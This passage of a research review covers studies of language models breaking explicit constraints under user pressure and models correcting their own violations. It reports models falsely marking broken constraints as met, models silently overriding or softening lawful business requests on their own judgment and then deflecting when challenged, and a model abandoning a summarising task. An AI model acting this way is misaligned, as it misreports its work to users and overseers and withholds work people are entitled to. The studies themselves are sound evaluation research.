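| GPT-5.4 mini | 15.8% | 68.4% | 2.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0% | 80.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen3 235B | 55.4% | 95.9% | 7.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.0% | 98.7% | 6.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 76.3% | 96.1% | 7.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.4% | 96.1% | 15.2% |

The rates are high partly because a brief has about six hard constraints on average, and breaking any one of them counts. Even Llama 3.3 70B fully met about 85% of the individual constraints.

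Under both judges, scores fell by about a third of a point from single proposals to pressure runs, but GPT-5.4 scored the same proposals about half a point lower than Opus did. Most scores under pressure were 3 or 4, on either side of the cut-off, so a slightly stricter judge finds many more proposals that fall short. GPT-5.4 ranked first under both judges, so bias towards its own output cannot explain its rank. The order of the lowest-ranked models depends on the judge.

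The average scores imply that, without any pressure, about 22% of single proposals lost points under Opus and about 70% under GPT-5.4. The implied figures for pressure runs are about 50% and 83%. The knows-but-violates rate therefore includes many lapses that pressure did not cause.

### Most constraints were stretched, not violated

A score of 3 means the proposal violated no constraint outright but stretched one or handled it ambiguously. A plan that stays within budget only by leaving out staff time might count as stretching the budget constraint. Opus gave this score to 91.1% of the knows-but-violates cases.

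Clear violations were less common, but they also rose under pressure. The share of proposals with at least one rose from 0.6% to 4.3% in Opus's ratings and from 3.6% to 26.6% in GPT-5.4's.

Three volunteers and Kruthof rated 109 of the runs without knowing which model or condition had produced them, and each run received three ratings. Based on the median rating for each constraint, 7.7% of single proposals (2 of 26) had an outright violation, compared with 21.4% of neutral runs (3 of 14) and 36.6% of pressure runs (15 of 41). On the 486 constraints that both people and a model judge checked, the people found 27 violations and the judge found none. The judge may have been more lenient because it also read each model's closing claims of compliance, which the raters did not see.

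The figures from human raters are imprecise. With samples of this size, the true rate could be from about 2% to 24% for single proposals and from 24% to 52% under pressure. The raters also differed widely in strictness. In one set of 55 runs, one rater flagged 31 violations and another flagged 86. Still, it is fairly safe to conclude that pressure causes real violations in a minority of proposals.

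### Reminders helped some models

Losing track of the brief doesn't seem to explain all the violations, since many remained after the models went back over it. The two checkpoints lowered the knows-but-violates rate from 55.4% to 36.0% for Qwen3 235B, but only from 76.3% to 72.4% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and from 93.4% to 92.1% for Llama 3.3 70B. Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed at 25.0%.

For Claude Sonnet 4.6, which GPT-5.4 judged in this comparison, the rate fell from 98.7% to 86.8%. An output limit cut off many of Sonnet's proposals. Of those that ended normally, all 26 from pressure runs fell short, compared with 11 of 20 from runs with checkpoints.

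The human ratings are also mixed. Raters judged that proposals stretched or violated 24.8% of individual constraints under pressure and 14.0% with checkpoints, but the share of runs with an outright violation was nearly the same (36.6% and 35.7%).

Kruthof also tried having GPT-5.4 mini name, after each of the first five turns, the constraints that a proposal was breaking. Of the four models the paper compares, only Flash-Lite improved detectably, by about 26 points. GPT-5.4 mini could be wrong, so its feedback is weaker than exact feedback from a verifier.

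The models' own checklists did not help identify which constraints they had broken. The prompts asked for a checklist of constraints at the end, and Kruthof compared the five commercial models' checklists with a judge's verdicts on the pressure and checkpoint runs. The judge found 282 cases in which a proposal had stretched or violated a constraint, and in 229 of them the constraint appeared in the model's own checklist. The models marked 223 of those 229 constraints as met, sometimes with a hedge, and flagged none. They also flagged none of the 4,052 constraints that the judge considered satisfied.

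Not all of the 223 statements are false, because the judge rated nearly all such departures as stretching the constraint, and it can be reasonable to describe a stretched constraint as met. Only 2 of the 282 cases included an open proposal to change the constraint, which is more telling.

### Later requests can outweigh earlier rules

In DriftBench, the brief stayed in the conversation throughout, and even the longest conversation filled only 6.3% of the model's available context. The results therefore make simple forgetting an unlikely cause in short conversations, but they do not rule it out in long ones. A model may also recall a rule when asked about it directly, even if that rule has little influence while the model is writing.

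Competition from later requests fits the results better than gradual forgetting does. Pressure lowered adherence by about a third of a point more than the neutral "Continue." did over the same number of turns. When Opus scored Flash-Lite's proposals at every turn, the share that fell short was 42.1% at turn 1, 78.9% at turn 2 and 86.8% at turn 5. Most of the increase came with the first request for a change, whereas gradual forgetting would have produced a steadier rise.

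Kruthof argues that deference to the latest message cannot be the only cause, because models that received the same requests behaved very differently. This objection is weak, since models may differ in how readily they defer. GPT-5.4 made its proposals more complex under pressure, as the user asked, but its average adherence barely changed. The requests and the constraints were therefore usually compatible.

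In tests with openly contradictory instructions, models also tend to follow the later one. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) uses 50 scenarios about tool calls and file writing, and places the competing instructions inside realistic text. Models followed the later instruction more than half the time in 25 of 26 combinations of model and thinking setting. When an operator's instruction came first, the gpt-oss models followed it 76% to 85% of the time if the instructions stood alone, but 46% to 70% of the time in realistic text. This may be because the rule in a realistic prompt is a single sentence in the middle of a long text.

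If the ticket company sends a follow-up such as "add more detail about the customer's history", the model may exceed the 80-word limit even if it could repeat the limit when asked. The company can reduce the ambiguity by stating whether the limit still applies.

### Bans on habits weaken in long conversations

DriftBench doesn't show what happens over a longer session. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) tested 12 models in conversations of up to 25 turns in March and April 2026. An omission constraint forbids something, and a commission constraint requires something.

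In each of 4,416 trials, a model investigated a simulated software fault. At turn 2 it read a policy file with three requirements, such as including the incident number in every response, and five prohibitions, such as never using bullet points. After a few specific requests, the user repeatedly told the model to continue, and then asked for a detailed report at turn 5, 10, 13, 16, 20 or 25. Code checked compliance with every rule.

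The trials also varied the rest of the context. Some added descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools, about 10,000 tokens in all, and others added nothing. A third group, run with only two models, added similarly long descriptions about routine monitoring.

Mistral Large 3 obeyed the ban on bullet points 73% of the time at turn 5 but 33% at turn 16, while it included the incident number every time. Only four of the 12 models had results for individual rules at each conversation length. Nemotron Super 120B and Qwen 3.5 397B showed the same pattern as Mistral, but Gemma 4 31B broke almost no rules at any length, so the decay is not inevitable.

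Gamage attributes it to "attention dilution", the idea that added text reduces the weight a model gives to the policy, but the experiment does not establish this. In Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, the two models that received the monitoring descriptions, the meaning of the cloud-tool descriptions accounted for 62% to 100% of their effect, so the amount of text was not the main factor. Neither model was among the three with the clear divergence. The question after the report asked for a calculation with timestamps, so it does not show whether the models could still restate the rules, and they may have forgotten them.

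Another explanation is that following the two kinds of rule affects the conversation differently. Each response that includes the incident number gives the model another example to copy. A response without bullet points provides no such visible example, and a single lapse gives the model an example of breaking the rule. The final request also makes bullet points more likely, because people commonly use them in incident reports.

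In DriftBench, prohibitions were among the types of constraint that models broke least often. Under pressure, models stretched or violated 3.6% of them, compared with 25.7% of resource limits. A model assigned these types, and only seven of the 234 constraints were resource limits, so the 25.7% figure is rough. Models probably break a prohibition more often when it forbids something they do by habit and the task gives them repeated chances to do it.

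Gamage, a security researcher, presents the decay as a security weakness and argues that a ban on bullet points works the same way as a ban on revealing passwords. But all eight rules concern format or wording, and Gamage acknowledges that the rate of decay for real security rules is untested. Training discourages revealing passwords more than it discourages using bullet points, so the rates could be quite different.

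### Models copy the pattern of earlier answers

Camassa and Shiller (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, isolated the effect of earlier answers. They told a model to answer every question in a certain way, then inserted between one and 50 earlier answers that broke this instruction. For example, the user asks the model to always reply "USA", but the conversation shows it replying "EU" each time. The user never withdraws the instruction, so the next answer shows whether the model follows the instruction or the pattern.

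The experiment covered 13 models, with 420 trials for each model and instruction. When the instruction required one fixed phrase, average compliance ranged from 1% for Qwen3 235B to 99% for Llama 3.3 70B, with a mean of 27%. For eight of the 13 models, one or two contrary answers reduced compliance to half or less.

Compliance was higher, at 43% on average, when the instruction called for varied text, such as a translation or a certain writing style. Follow-up tests on three models suggest that the variety of the answers matters more than whether the model has to engage with the question. When models had to read each question and sort it into "science" or "humanities", compliance was similar to that for fixed phrases. Compliance was at least as high for writing varied facts on an unrelated topic as for translation and style.

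Llama 3.3 70B resisted repeated phrases better than any other model, but it had the highest knows-but-violates rate in DriftBench under the Opus judge. Resisting patterns and resisting later requests therefore seem to be separate abilities, though the two results come from very different tests.

Camassa and Shiller point out that the set-up is artificial, because they scripted the conversation history that contradicts the instruction. The user also never complains about the earlier answers, which could reasonably be read as accepting them. The experiment does show that a pattern of earlier answers can override a clear instruction, even when the failure can't be explained by forgetting, a new request or a hard task. Neither author works for a company whose models they tested.

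The models predicted their own behaviour poorly. When asked beforehand whether they would follow the instruction to give a fixed phrase, they predicted compliance in 14.3% of cases but complied in 26.8%. Llama 3.3 70B predicted compliance in 13.8% of cases and complied in 93.1%. In coding tasks, however, models tend to overestimate their compliance. A model's own account is therefore weak evidence about why it breaks a rule.

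### Does training reward finishing over complying?

Ye and colleagues suspected that rewards for completing a task encourage excess tool calls in CCTU. This is plausible because a reward based only on the final result does not penalize violations along the way.

*Unfinished-Bench* (2026) provides indirect evidence from pairs of runs in which an agent broke a rule only when told to persist. After these violations, Gemma 4 26B falsely claimed compliance in 12 of 20 runs, and Muse Glimmer 30B did so in 12 of 19. Qwen 3.8 27B never did so in its 10 runs, nor did DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in its 5. Six of the 12 models disclosed the violation in most of their runs, so they could at least recognise it afterwards.

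The sample includes only pairs in which the violation occurred when the model was told to persist and not otherwise. The pairs therefore show how models report violations, but not how often persistence causes them. The instruction to persist is also part of the prompt, so its effect could come from competition between instructions, whatever the model's training rewarded.

Camassa and Shiller compared three training stages of OLMo 3.1 32B and found that training on preferred answers improved resistance to patterns more than the other stages did. Training clearly affects compliance, but whether rewards for finishing cause violations is still unknown. A direct test would train two copies of a model, one with a reward for completion alone and one with a penalty for violations.

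### When models substitute their own judgment

Camassa and Shiller also found that compliance depends on what the instruction asks for. Across the 13 models, compliance averaged 32% when the instruction was to say "I love being helpful" and 18% when it was to say "I hate being helpful". It averaged 33% for a true statement about the shape of the earth and 23% for a false one. Most models showed little difference, but Claude Opus 4.6 followed 87% of the instructions that matched its trained values or knowledge and 6% of those that did not. In the mismatched cases, the earlier answers also expressed the view the model would prefer, so both those answers and the model's training favored breaking the instruction.

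Ordinary business requests can produce a similar problem, the silent override, in which a response weakens or changes what the user asked for without saying so. *I Know Better Than You* (AlShikh, 2026) tested 15 models on 145 clear, lawful requests from 12 business areas, such as writing a staff policy or drafting payment terms that the parties had already negotiated.

Claude Opus 5.5 silently overrode the request in 42.8% of cases and Claude Fable 5.2 in 29.7%. Excluding prompts with incomplete results raises these figures to 46.3% and 35.8%. The other 13 models did so in 5.8% of cases on average, with Gemini 4 Neon at 13.8% and GPT-6.2 Sol at 12.4%.

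| Business area | The two Claude models | The other 13 models |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | 70.8% | 19.9% |
| Human resources | 66.7% | 5.1% |
| Healthcare operations | 65.4% | 5.9% |
| Finance and wealth management | 65.4% | 6.5% |

The Claude models overrode constraints most often in fields where a mistake can harm someone, which fits the idea that they were applying their own view of what was prudent. They were probably able to write the requested text, because it takes much the same drafting skills as the softened version.

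AlShikh also challenged Claude over 65 overrides in four-turn conversations. Claude admitted substituting its own judgment in 75.4% of them, and in 20.0% it deflected, denied the edit or kept its caveats. The admissions are weak evidence of why Claude overrode the constraints, since a model may agree with an accusation just because the user presses it.

AlShikh co-founded Writer, a company that sells its own language models to businesses, and so has a commercial interest in how competing models perform on such requests. It is also harder to judge whether a draft "weakens" an instruction than whether it exceeds 80 words. The gap between the Claude models and the others is too large to be chance, but a group with no stake in the result should repeat the test before anyone relies on the exact rates.

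Similar behaviour appears in summaries. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) gives examples in which GPT-4o reversed a claim from the source document without saying so, despite a system prompt intended to prevent this. In another example, a model identified the document as fabricated propaganda in its written reasoning and abandoned the summarising task in its output. The paper attributes this behaviour to alignment training, which teaches models to be helpful, honest and harmless. The examples are consistent with this explanation but cannot establish it.

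### Inability or a choice not to comply

Here, a model "chooses" not to comply if it can produce a compliant output in the same situation but follows something else instead. The word doesn't imply conscious intent. One way to detect a choice is to change which instruction has priority without making the task easier.

*Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Wu, 2026) tested two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, on 40 small Python projects. Each project's instruction file asked for one convention, such as `print`, while the existing code used another, such as `logging`. When the agents added a feature to each project, only 4.2% of their choices matched the existing code. After Wu added one sentence giving the code priority, 91.4% did.

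The sentence gave no help with programming, so the agents must already have been able to follow the code. They had also noticed the conflict. Claude Code pointed it out in 79 of 80 runs and followed the file anyway. The agents were arguably right to follow the file, since it was an explicit instruction and the code was not, but the result shows how strongly a model's behaviour can depend on which source it ranks higher.

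Models often make such decisions without telling the user. *Silent Arbitration* (2026) gave five small and mid-sized models pairs of conflicting personas with no rule about which took priority. The models frequently favoured one persona and often did not mention the conflict while doing the task, though they acknowledged it when asked directly.

Other failures fit neither description well. All of Camassa and Shiller's models can write "USA", so they don't fail because they are unable to produce the text. With reasoning turned on, average compliance with the fixed-phrase instructions rose from 17% to 64% for GPT-5.2 and from 2% to 68% for Hermes 4 70B. Yet Hermes sometimes identified the rule and reached the correct answer in its reasoning, then wrote the pattern anyway. A model that plans its sentences correctly and then miscounts the words also fails to carry its plan through to the output.

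A correct restatement therefore shows only that the model can find the rule. The model must still give the rule enough weight against whatever competes with it, and then write something that satisfies it. DriftBench cannot show which of these later steps failed. Its system prompt already included an instruction to put the brief first, and most of the models still violated the brief, so a general statement of priority is evidently not always enough. Wu's sentence may have worked better because it specified the exact conflict and which side should take priority.

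## Can models fix violations that nobody points out?

A model that can restate a rule it has just broken might catch the violation on a second look. Suppose the ticket company gives the model back its 93-word summary, which lacks a ticket number, and asks it to check and improve the text. The model must notice both violations, fix them, and leave the rest of the summary intact. It could fail at the last step if, while cutting the text to 78 words, it drops a bracket that the JSON needs.

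Small losses at each step add up. If a model notices the violations in half of its non-compliant answers, repairs them in 80% of those cases, and avoids new violations in 90% of the repaired answers, revision fixes only 36% of the non-compliant answers. The model may also spoil answers that were already compliant. Let *J* be the joint compliance rate before revision, *f* the share of non-compliant answers that revision fixes, and *b* the share of compliant answers that it breaks. The joint rate then changes by

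$$(1-J)f - Jb$$

Revision helps less when the joint rate is already high, because there are fewer failing answers to fix and more passing answers to break. If revision fixes 36% of failing answers (*f*) and breaks 5% of passing ones (*b*), a joint rate of 40% rises to 59.6%, but a joint rate of 90% falls to 89.1%.

### The early dispute

Early results on unaided revision were promising. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) had a model write an answer, write feedback on it and revise it, for up to four rounds. The scores of GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 rose by an average of about 20 points across seven tasks. When asked to write text that used 20 to 30 given concepts, GPT-4 improved its score from 15% to 45%.

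In mathematics, the same method gained at most 0.2 points because the models rarely detected their own errors. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" for 94% of the answers. When an outside source told the model its answer was wrong, the gain exceeded 5 points.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that revision could do harm. On 200 school-level mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 89.0% after two rounds of unaided revision. It rose to 97.5% when the researchers used the correct answers to decide when to stop, which prevented GPT-4 from changing a right answer to a wrong one. GPT-4 started with 191 right answers and only nine wrong ones, so revision had far more chances to introduce errors than to fix them.

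Huang and colleagues also re-examined the task with the required concepts, which is the closest of these early tests to an explicit constraint. The original prompt did not clearly state that the text had to include every concept, and this was made clear only at the feedback stage. With that prompt, a revision process with seven calls to the model raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's coverage of the concepts from 53.0% to 61.1%. When Huang and colleagues stated the requirement at the start, a single request produced 81.8% coverage, and revision lowered this to 75.1%.

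A year later, Ferraz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Self-Correction with DECRIM*, tested revision on prompts with several explicit constraints. In their method, one model lists the constraints in the prompt, a critic checks the answer against each of them, and the model that wrote the answer revises it if the critic finds a violation. The model that wrote and revised the answers was always Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model. The researchers varied the source of the list and the critic, and tested each combination on IFEval and on RealInstruct, a set of 302 real user requests with 1,055 constraints.

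| Source of the list | Critic | Joint rate, RealInstruct | Joint rate, IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No list | No revision | 76.8% | 60.1% |
| No list | Mistral, using Self-Refine | 77.2% | 59.5% |
| Mistral | Mistral | 75.2% | 60.1% |
| Mistral | Mistral, trained on GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts | 80.5% | 60.8% |
| Correct list | Mistral | 78.5% | 62.3% |
| Correct list | Mistral, trained on GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts | 82.4% | 64.9% |
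| Correct list | GPT-4 | not tested | 68.2% |
| Correct list | The benchmark's own judge or verifier | 93.7% | 80.4% |

Mistral gained almost nothing from revision when it handled every step itself, because it was poor at detecting violations. Ferraz and colleagues measured detection with an F1 score, which combines the share of unmet constraints that a critic finds with the share of its reported violations that are real. Mistral scored 21.9 out of 100, compared with 65.5 for GPT-4 Turbo and 66.9 and 75.9 for two sets of human annotators.

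Repair was less of a problem. With the best critic, Mistral fixed about half of its non-compliant answers on IFEval and nearly three quarters on RealInstruct. These figures are somewhat inflated, because the critic was also the scorer and Ferraz and colleagues report the best of up to ten rounds. Revision also reduced quality on IFEval, where a separate model preferred the first version of the revised answers 30.6% of the time and the final version 20.4%. On RealInstruct, it preferred the final version more often.

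### RefineBench: many models, little unaided progress

These early results came from older models, most of which did not reason at length before answering. In November 2025, Lee and colleagues tested 34 models, including many reasoning models, on the 1,000 problems of *RefineBench*. The largest of its 11 fields are mathematics, humanities and social science, statistics, and law. Each problem has a checklist of about ten yes-or-no items, and GPT-4.1 judges whether an answer meets them.

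Each model gave a first answer and could then revise it up to four times. In the unaided condition, the researchers told the model to continue unless there was nothing left to refine. In the guided condition, they listed the checklist items that its last answer had failed. The table shows the share of problems on which an answer met the whole checklist.

| Model | First answer | Fifth turn, unaided | Fifth turn, told which items failed |
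|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 29.1% | 79.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.4% | 21.8% | 95.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 22.9% | 25.5% | 88.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 20.8% | 98.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1% | 7.9% | 91.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.7% | 4.6% | 69.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4% | 1.0% | 30.1% |

Without guidance, no model gained more than 2.6 points, and one lost 2.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro's gain of 1.8 points amounts to 18 problems out of 1,000. With guidance, most of the larger models satisfied the checklist on the great majority of problems, but Llama 3.1 8B still failed on most problems. A small model may be unable to fix a violation even when told what is missing.

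GPT-5's guided score is surprisingly low, possibly because of the test's 10,000-token limit. GPT-5's first answers met only 53.4% of individual checklist items, compared with 72.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, although the two models satisfied the whole checklist almost equally often. That pattern would arise if some of GPT-5's answers ran out of tokens and failed nearly every item.

Models gained more from unaided revision in a few fields. In law, Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 5.0, but there are only 142 law problems, so these gains amount to about 11 and 7 problems. GPT-5 did poorly at revising law answers but improved in mathematics and statistics. Letting Gemini 2.5 Pro reason for longer raised its scores but did not make it improve much more from one turn to the next.

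Most models also stopped revising after three or four turns on average, when the great majority of their answers still failed at least one item. Models that continued for longer tended to score lower, but the extra rounds may not have caused the low scores, since weaker models may have been less likely to stop.

### Revision often damaged what was already right

A developer who looked only at the nearly flat joint rates would miss that most models met fewer individual constraints by the end. Between the first and fifth turns, the per-constraint rate fell for 21 of the 34 models, including all 13 that do not reason at length before answering. Llama 4 Maverick's fell from 47.3% to 37.5%. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell slightly, from 72.5% to 71.4%, while the share of its answers that met every constraint rose.

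Lee and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1's first revision changed little, but its second turned 19.1% of all checklist items from met to unmet and only 8.1% from unmet to met. The second revision lost more than two fifths of the items that the previous answer had satisfied. DeepSeek-R1 also used about 70% fewer reasoning tokens after the first turn.

Some of this damage may come from how models present a revision. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 concluded on the third turn that its solution was complete and more detail would only make it wordy. If a model then replies with a short confirmation or summary, the judge scores only that reply and marks the missing steps as failures. A person reading the conversation would still have the full solution, but a program that keeps only the latest output would lose it.

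### Most of the gain came from learning the requirements

Lee and colleagues conclude that models can revise well but struggle to identify what needs fixing. The comparison between 31.3% and 94.7% exaggerates this weakness, at least for explicit constraints, because a model revising without help never sees the checklist and has to guess many of the requirements. Huang and colleagues raised a similar objection to Self-Refine.

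In a third, more informative condition, Lee and colleagues gave two models the complete checklist at each revision without saying which items the last answer had failed. The last column of the table shows the net share of answers that failed at the second turn but passed by the fifth, after subtracting any answers that revision spoiled.

| Model | Help at each revision | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 5 | Net repair after turn 2 |
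|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 29.5% | 30.7% | 31.3% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Whole checklist | 29.5% | 70.7% | 75.8% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Failed items | 29.5% | 76.4% | 94.7% | 78% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | None | 4.7% | 4.8% | 4.6% | none |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Whole checklist | 4.7% | 45.0% | 48.2% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Failed items | 4.7% | 43.2% | 69.7% | 47% |

Both models first saw the checklist at the second turn, and their scores rose by about 40 points. This rise is weak evidence of self-correction, because the second answer was in effect a first attempt at a properly specified task. For both models, the checklist alone accounts for about two thirds of the gap between unaided and guided revision at the fifth turn.

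The later turns are much closer to the ticket example, because the model had already answered with the full list of requirements and the researchers only repeated it. Gemini 2.5 Pro fixed about a sixth of its remaining failures in three more rounds, and Llama 3.1 70B fixed very few. When the researchers told the models which requirements they had failed, the models fixed far more. Models therefore do have trouble noticing violations of requirements they have already been given, but less than the headline comparison suggests.

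Judge errors probably widen the remaining gap. In a check by Lee and colleagues, GPT-4.1's verdicts matched human ones 90% of the time, and even rare false rejections add up over ten items. A model working alone cannot detect a false rejection. Guidance identifies the rejected item, so the model can reword that part until the judge accepts it.

Another weakness of the guided scores is that the feedback can reveal part of the answer. For most problems, models wrote the checklist from a reference answer and were told to make each item detailed and specific. The researchers then turned each failed item into advice by changing "Does the response…?" to "The response should…". In one statistics problem, the model must decide whether each of six statements about random variables is true or false. If a checklist item were "Does the response identify the third statement as false?", the feedback would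 give the model that part of the answer.

The same concern applies to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 75.8%, because the whole checklist contains the same hints. Claude Opus 4.1's 98.4% is therefore good evidence that it can use detailed advice, but weaker evidence that it could have solved the problems if told only where it had gone wrong. Feedback about a word limit contains no such hints, since telling a model that its summary is 13 words too long doesn't reveal which words to cut.

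Lee and colleagues also gave models feedback on only half of the checklist. The models generally fixed the items it covered but still struggled with the others. If the ticket company mentions only the missing ticket number, the model might not check the length.

### When the constraints were in the prompt from the start

Vasileva tested unaided revision in Constraint Saturation Evaluation, where the first prompt states every constraint and code checks the answers. Vasileva asked three models to check and revise their own answers, which were included in the request. The table shows how their joint compliance rates changed. The first column gives each model's overall joint rate in the main test.

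| Model | Overall joint rate before revision | Change after one revision |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49.6% | 0.0 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 64.2% | +3.7 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22.4% | +11.5 points |

Based on the overall rates, GPT-5.5 fixed about a tenth of its non-compliant answers and DeepSeek V4 Pro about 15%, after subtracting compliant answers that they made non-compliant. These shares are close to what Gemini 2.5 Pro achieved in *RefineBench* once it had seen the checklist, though the tasks and models are very different. Claude's result could mean either that it changed nothing important or that its repairs and new violations cancelled out, and the published figures don't show which.

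Vasileva argues that revision helps most where a model is least reliable, because a second pass fixes borderline answers. DeepSeek's results fit this explanation, but Claude complied less often than GPT-5.5 and still gained nothing from revision. With only three models, any such pattern is weak.

DeepSeek's 11.5-point gain may also have little to do with noticing violations. In the main test, where the token limit hurt its performance, it left out the requested answer tags in about a quarter of its responses. A second pass gives it another chance to finish an answer and tag it, which could account for some of the gain.

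The comparison is also imprecise. Some second-pass attempts produced no answer, and Vasileva calls the results directional because the two sets do not match exactly. The constraints were unusually difficult, and a model may notice that its sentences have the wrong word counts but still miscount when it rewrites them. The small gains therefore do not show that noticing violations was the main obstacle here, as it was for Mistral.

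For ordinary prompts, revision could fix more violations than it introduces, or the reverse. A missing ticket number is easy to spot and add, so a second look might often fix it. But a model that rarely omits the number has few such mistakes to fix, and each revision could break the word limit.

### Do models overestimate their own compliance?

When a model wrongly assesses its output as compliant, nothing prompts a revision. *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (Tang, April 2026) reports evidence of this from programming tasks. The study mainly compared short coded labels with full sentences as ways of stating rules, and found no detectable difference in compliance.

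In the main experiment, one model call wrote a design, another wrote the code, and a third audited the code. Each task had six rules, such as a required programming language or software library. Across 247 complete runs, the code broke 47 of 1,482 rules, or 3.2%. Most violations involved rules that conflicted with what the models usually do. On one web-design task, models broke a ban on inline styles, which put formatting instructions directly in the page code, in 19 of 21 runs.

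Tang observes that models described the rules correctly in their plans and then broke them in the code, much as models in DriftBench restated research briefs that their proposals violated. Some of the coding failures resulted from the prompt. One task required both separate style files and a single output file, so no revision could fully satisfy both rules.

The claim that models overestimated their compliance is much less certain. The auditor, a Claude Opus model, judged that the code met 96.3% of the rules, while the checking program found that it met 95.0%. The auditor was more lenient than the program in 29 cases and stricter in 11.

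But the 95.0% appears to come from before Tang corrected the checking program. The program first reported 73 violations, which gives a compliance rate of 95.1%, but Tang found that 26 of them came from errors in the program. The remaining 47 give a rate of 96.8%, slightly higher than the auditor's estimate. So the auditor did not overestimate compliance on average, and many of its 29 lenient verdicts may have been correct. Tang also withdrew an apparently larger gap for DeepSeek after discovering that a platform fault had produced identical files for different tasks.

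DriftBench provides better evidence that models overestimate how well they meet constraints. Its models marked nearly all the listed constraints as met even when a judge considered them stretched or broken, though many of those cases were borderline.

An average compliance estimate is a poor test of whether a model notices violations. An auditor that approved everything in Tang's experiment would have overestimated compliance by only 3.2 points while missing every violation. Revision depends on how many real violations the model finds and how often it raises a false alarm. The ticket company could measure both by mixing summaries with known violations into a set of compliant ones and asking the model to check them all.

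## Does exact feedback make correction reliable?

With exact feedback, a model doesn't have to find its own violations. The ticket company's verifier might report that the summary has 93 words when the limit is 80, and that it lacks the number 4817. If the next draft still breaks either rule, the model has failed to act on a correct report.

That reasoning holds only if the task is possible. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang et al., September 2026) takes its length targets from human-written texts, and each of its other tasks comes with a human-written answer that passes the same verifier.

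### Nineteen models with complete reports

The researchers tested 19 models on three kinds of task, with 480 cases of each:

- Exact-length tasks require an exact number of words, from 10 to 500, and usually about four specified words or phrases.
- Lexical tasks require certain words to appear anywhere in the text, at given positions, or at the ends of sentences.
- Compositional tasks require a certain number of sentences and also either ban some words or limit the length of each sentence.

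A model writes a first draft and can revise it up to eight times. Before each revision, it receives its full draft and a report of every remaining violation. Revision stops once a draft satisfies all the constraints. The table shows the joint compliance rate before and after revision.

| Model | Exact length | Lexical | Compositional | Mean final rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.2% → 99.6% | 71.9% → 99.8% | 96.5% → 100% | 99.8% |
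| Claude Opus 5 | 7.3% → 99.0% | 52.9% → 98.8% | 98.5% → 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.7% → 96.2% | 51.3% → 82.3% | 96.9% → 99.8% | 92.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5% → 79.4% | 33.3% → 50.8% | 71.3% → 97.3% | 75.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.8% → 68.5% | 46.7% → 58.8% | 85.8% → 99.8% | 75.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.8% → 70.1% | 44.8% → 54.8% | 77.1% → 97.1% | 74.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.3% → 88.1% | 16.0% → 42.9% | 56.9% → 86.7% | 72.6% |
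| Qwen3.7 Plus | 2.9% → 43.0% | 47.3% → 65.4% | 91.9% → 98.5% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.8% → 30.0% | 24.6% → 40.2% | 75.0% → 97.9% | 56.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.4% → 29.6% | 27.9% → 34.2% | 61.0% → 74.2% | 46.0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.2% → 1.5% | 22.7% → 24.2% | 26.0% → 26.5% | 17.4% |

Exact feedback makes correction reliable for the strongest models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, at least on short texts with rules that a program can check. Most of the other models often failed even with exact feedback.

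The 12 models that the researchers ran on their own machines averaged 39.3%. All 12 date from 2024 or 2025 and have at most 32 billion parameters, and the researchers turned thinking mode off wherever they could. Their low scores are therefore a poor guide to what current leading models can do.

A model can also have a high final rate despite repairing poorly, because that rate includes first drafts that already complied. On lexical tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol repaired 99% of its non-compliant first drafts, Claude Opus 5 97%, Gemini 3.6 Flash 64%, Qwen3.7 Plus 34% and DeepSeek V4 Flash 18%. A quarter of the lexical tasks just require certain words to appear somewhere. A model that completed only those tasks would score 25%, which is probably close to what Qwen3 1.7B did.

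Even the best models needed several rounds to reach an exact word count. After one revision, GPT-5.6 Sol had satisfied 32.4% of the exact-length tasks and Claude Opus 5 had satisfied 42.4%. After four, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 96.0% and Claude Opus 5 had reached 90.6%. A company that allows only one revision would benefit much less than the final rates suggest. The ticket company's limit is easier to meet, though, because any length up to 80 words is acceptable.

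### The same draft in different hands

Models may revise badly only because they started from worse drafts. To test this, Jiang and colleagues paired Llama 3.1 8B with other models and gave both models in each pair the same first drafts for 240 exact-length tasks.

| Who wrote the draft | Success when Llama 3.1 8B revised it | Success when the other model revised it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.2% | 33.8% (Gemma 2 9B) |
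| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.2% | 17.1% (Qwen3 14B) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.2% | 12.9% (GLM-4 9B) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 81.2% | 25.4% (Gemma 2 9B) |
| Qwen3 14B | 84.6% | 15.8% (Qwen3 14B) |
| GLM-4 9B | 85.4% | 8.3% (GLM-4 9B) |

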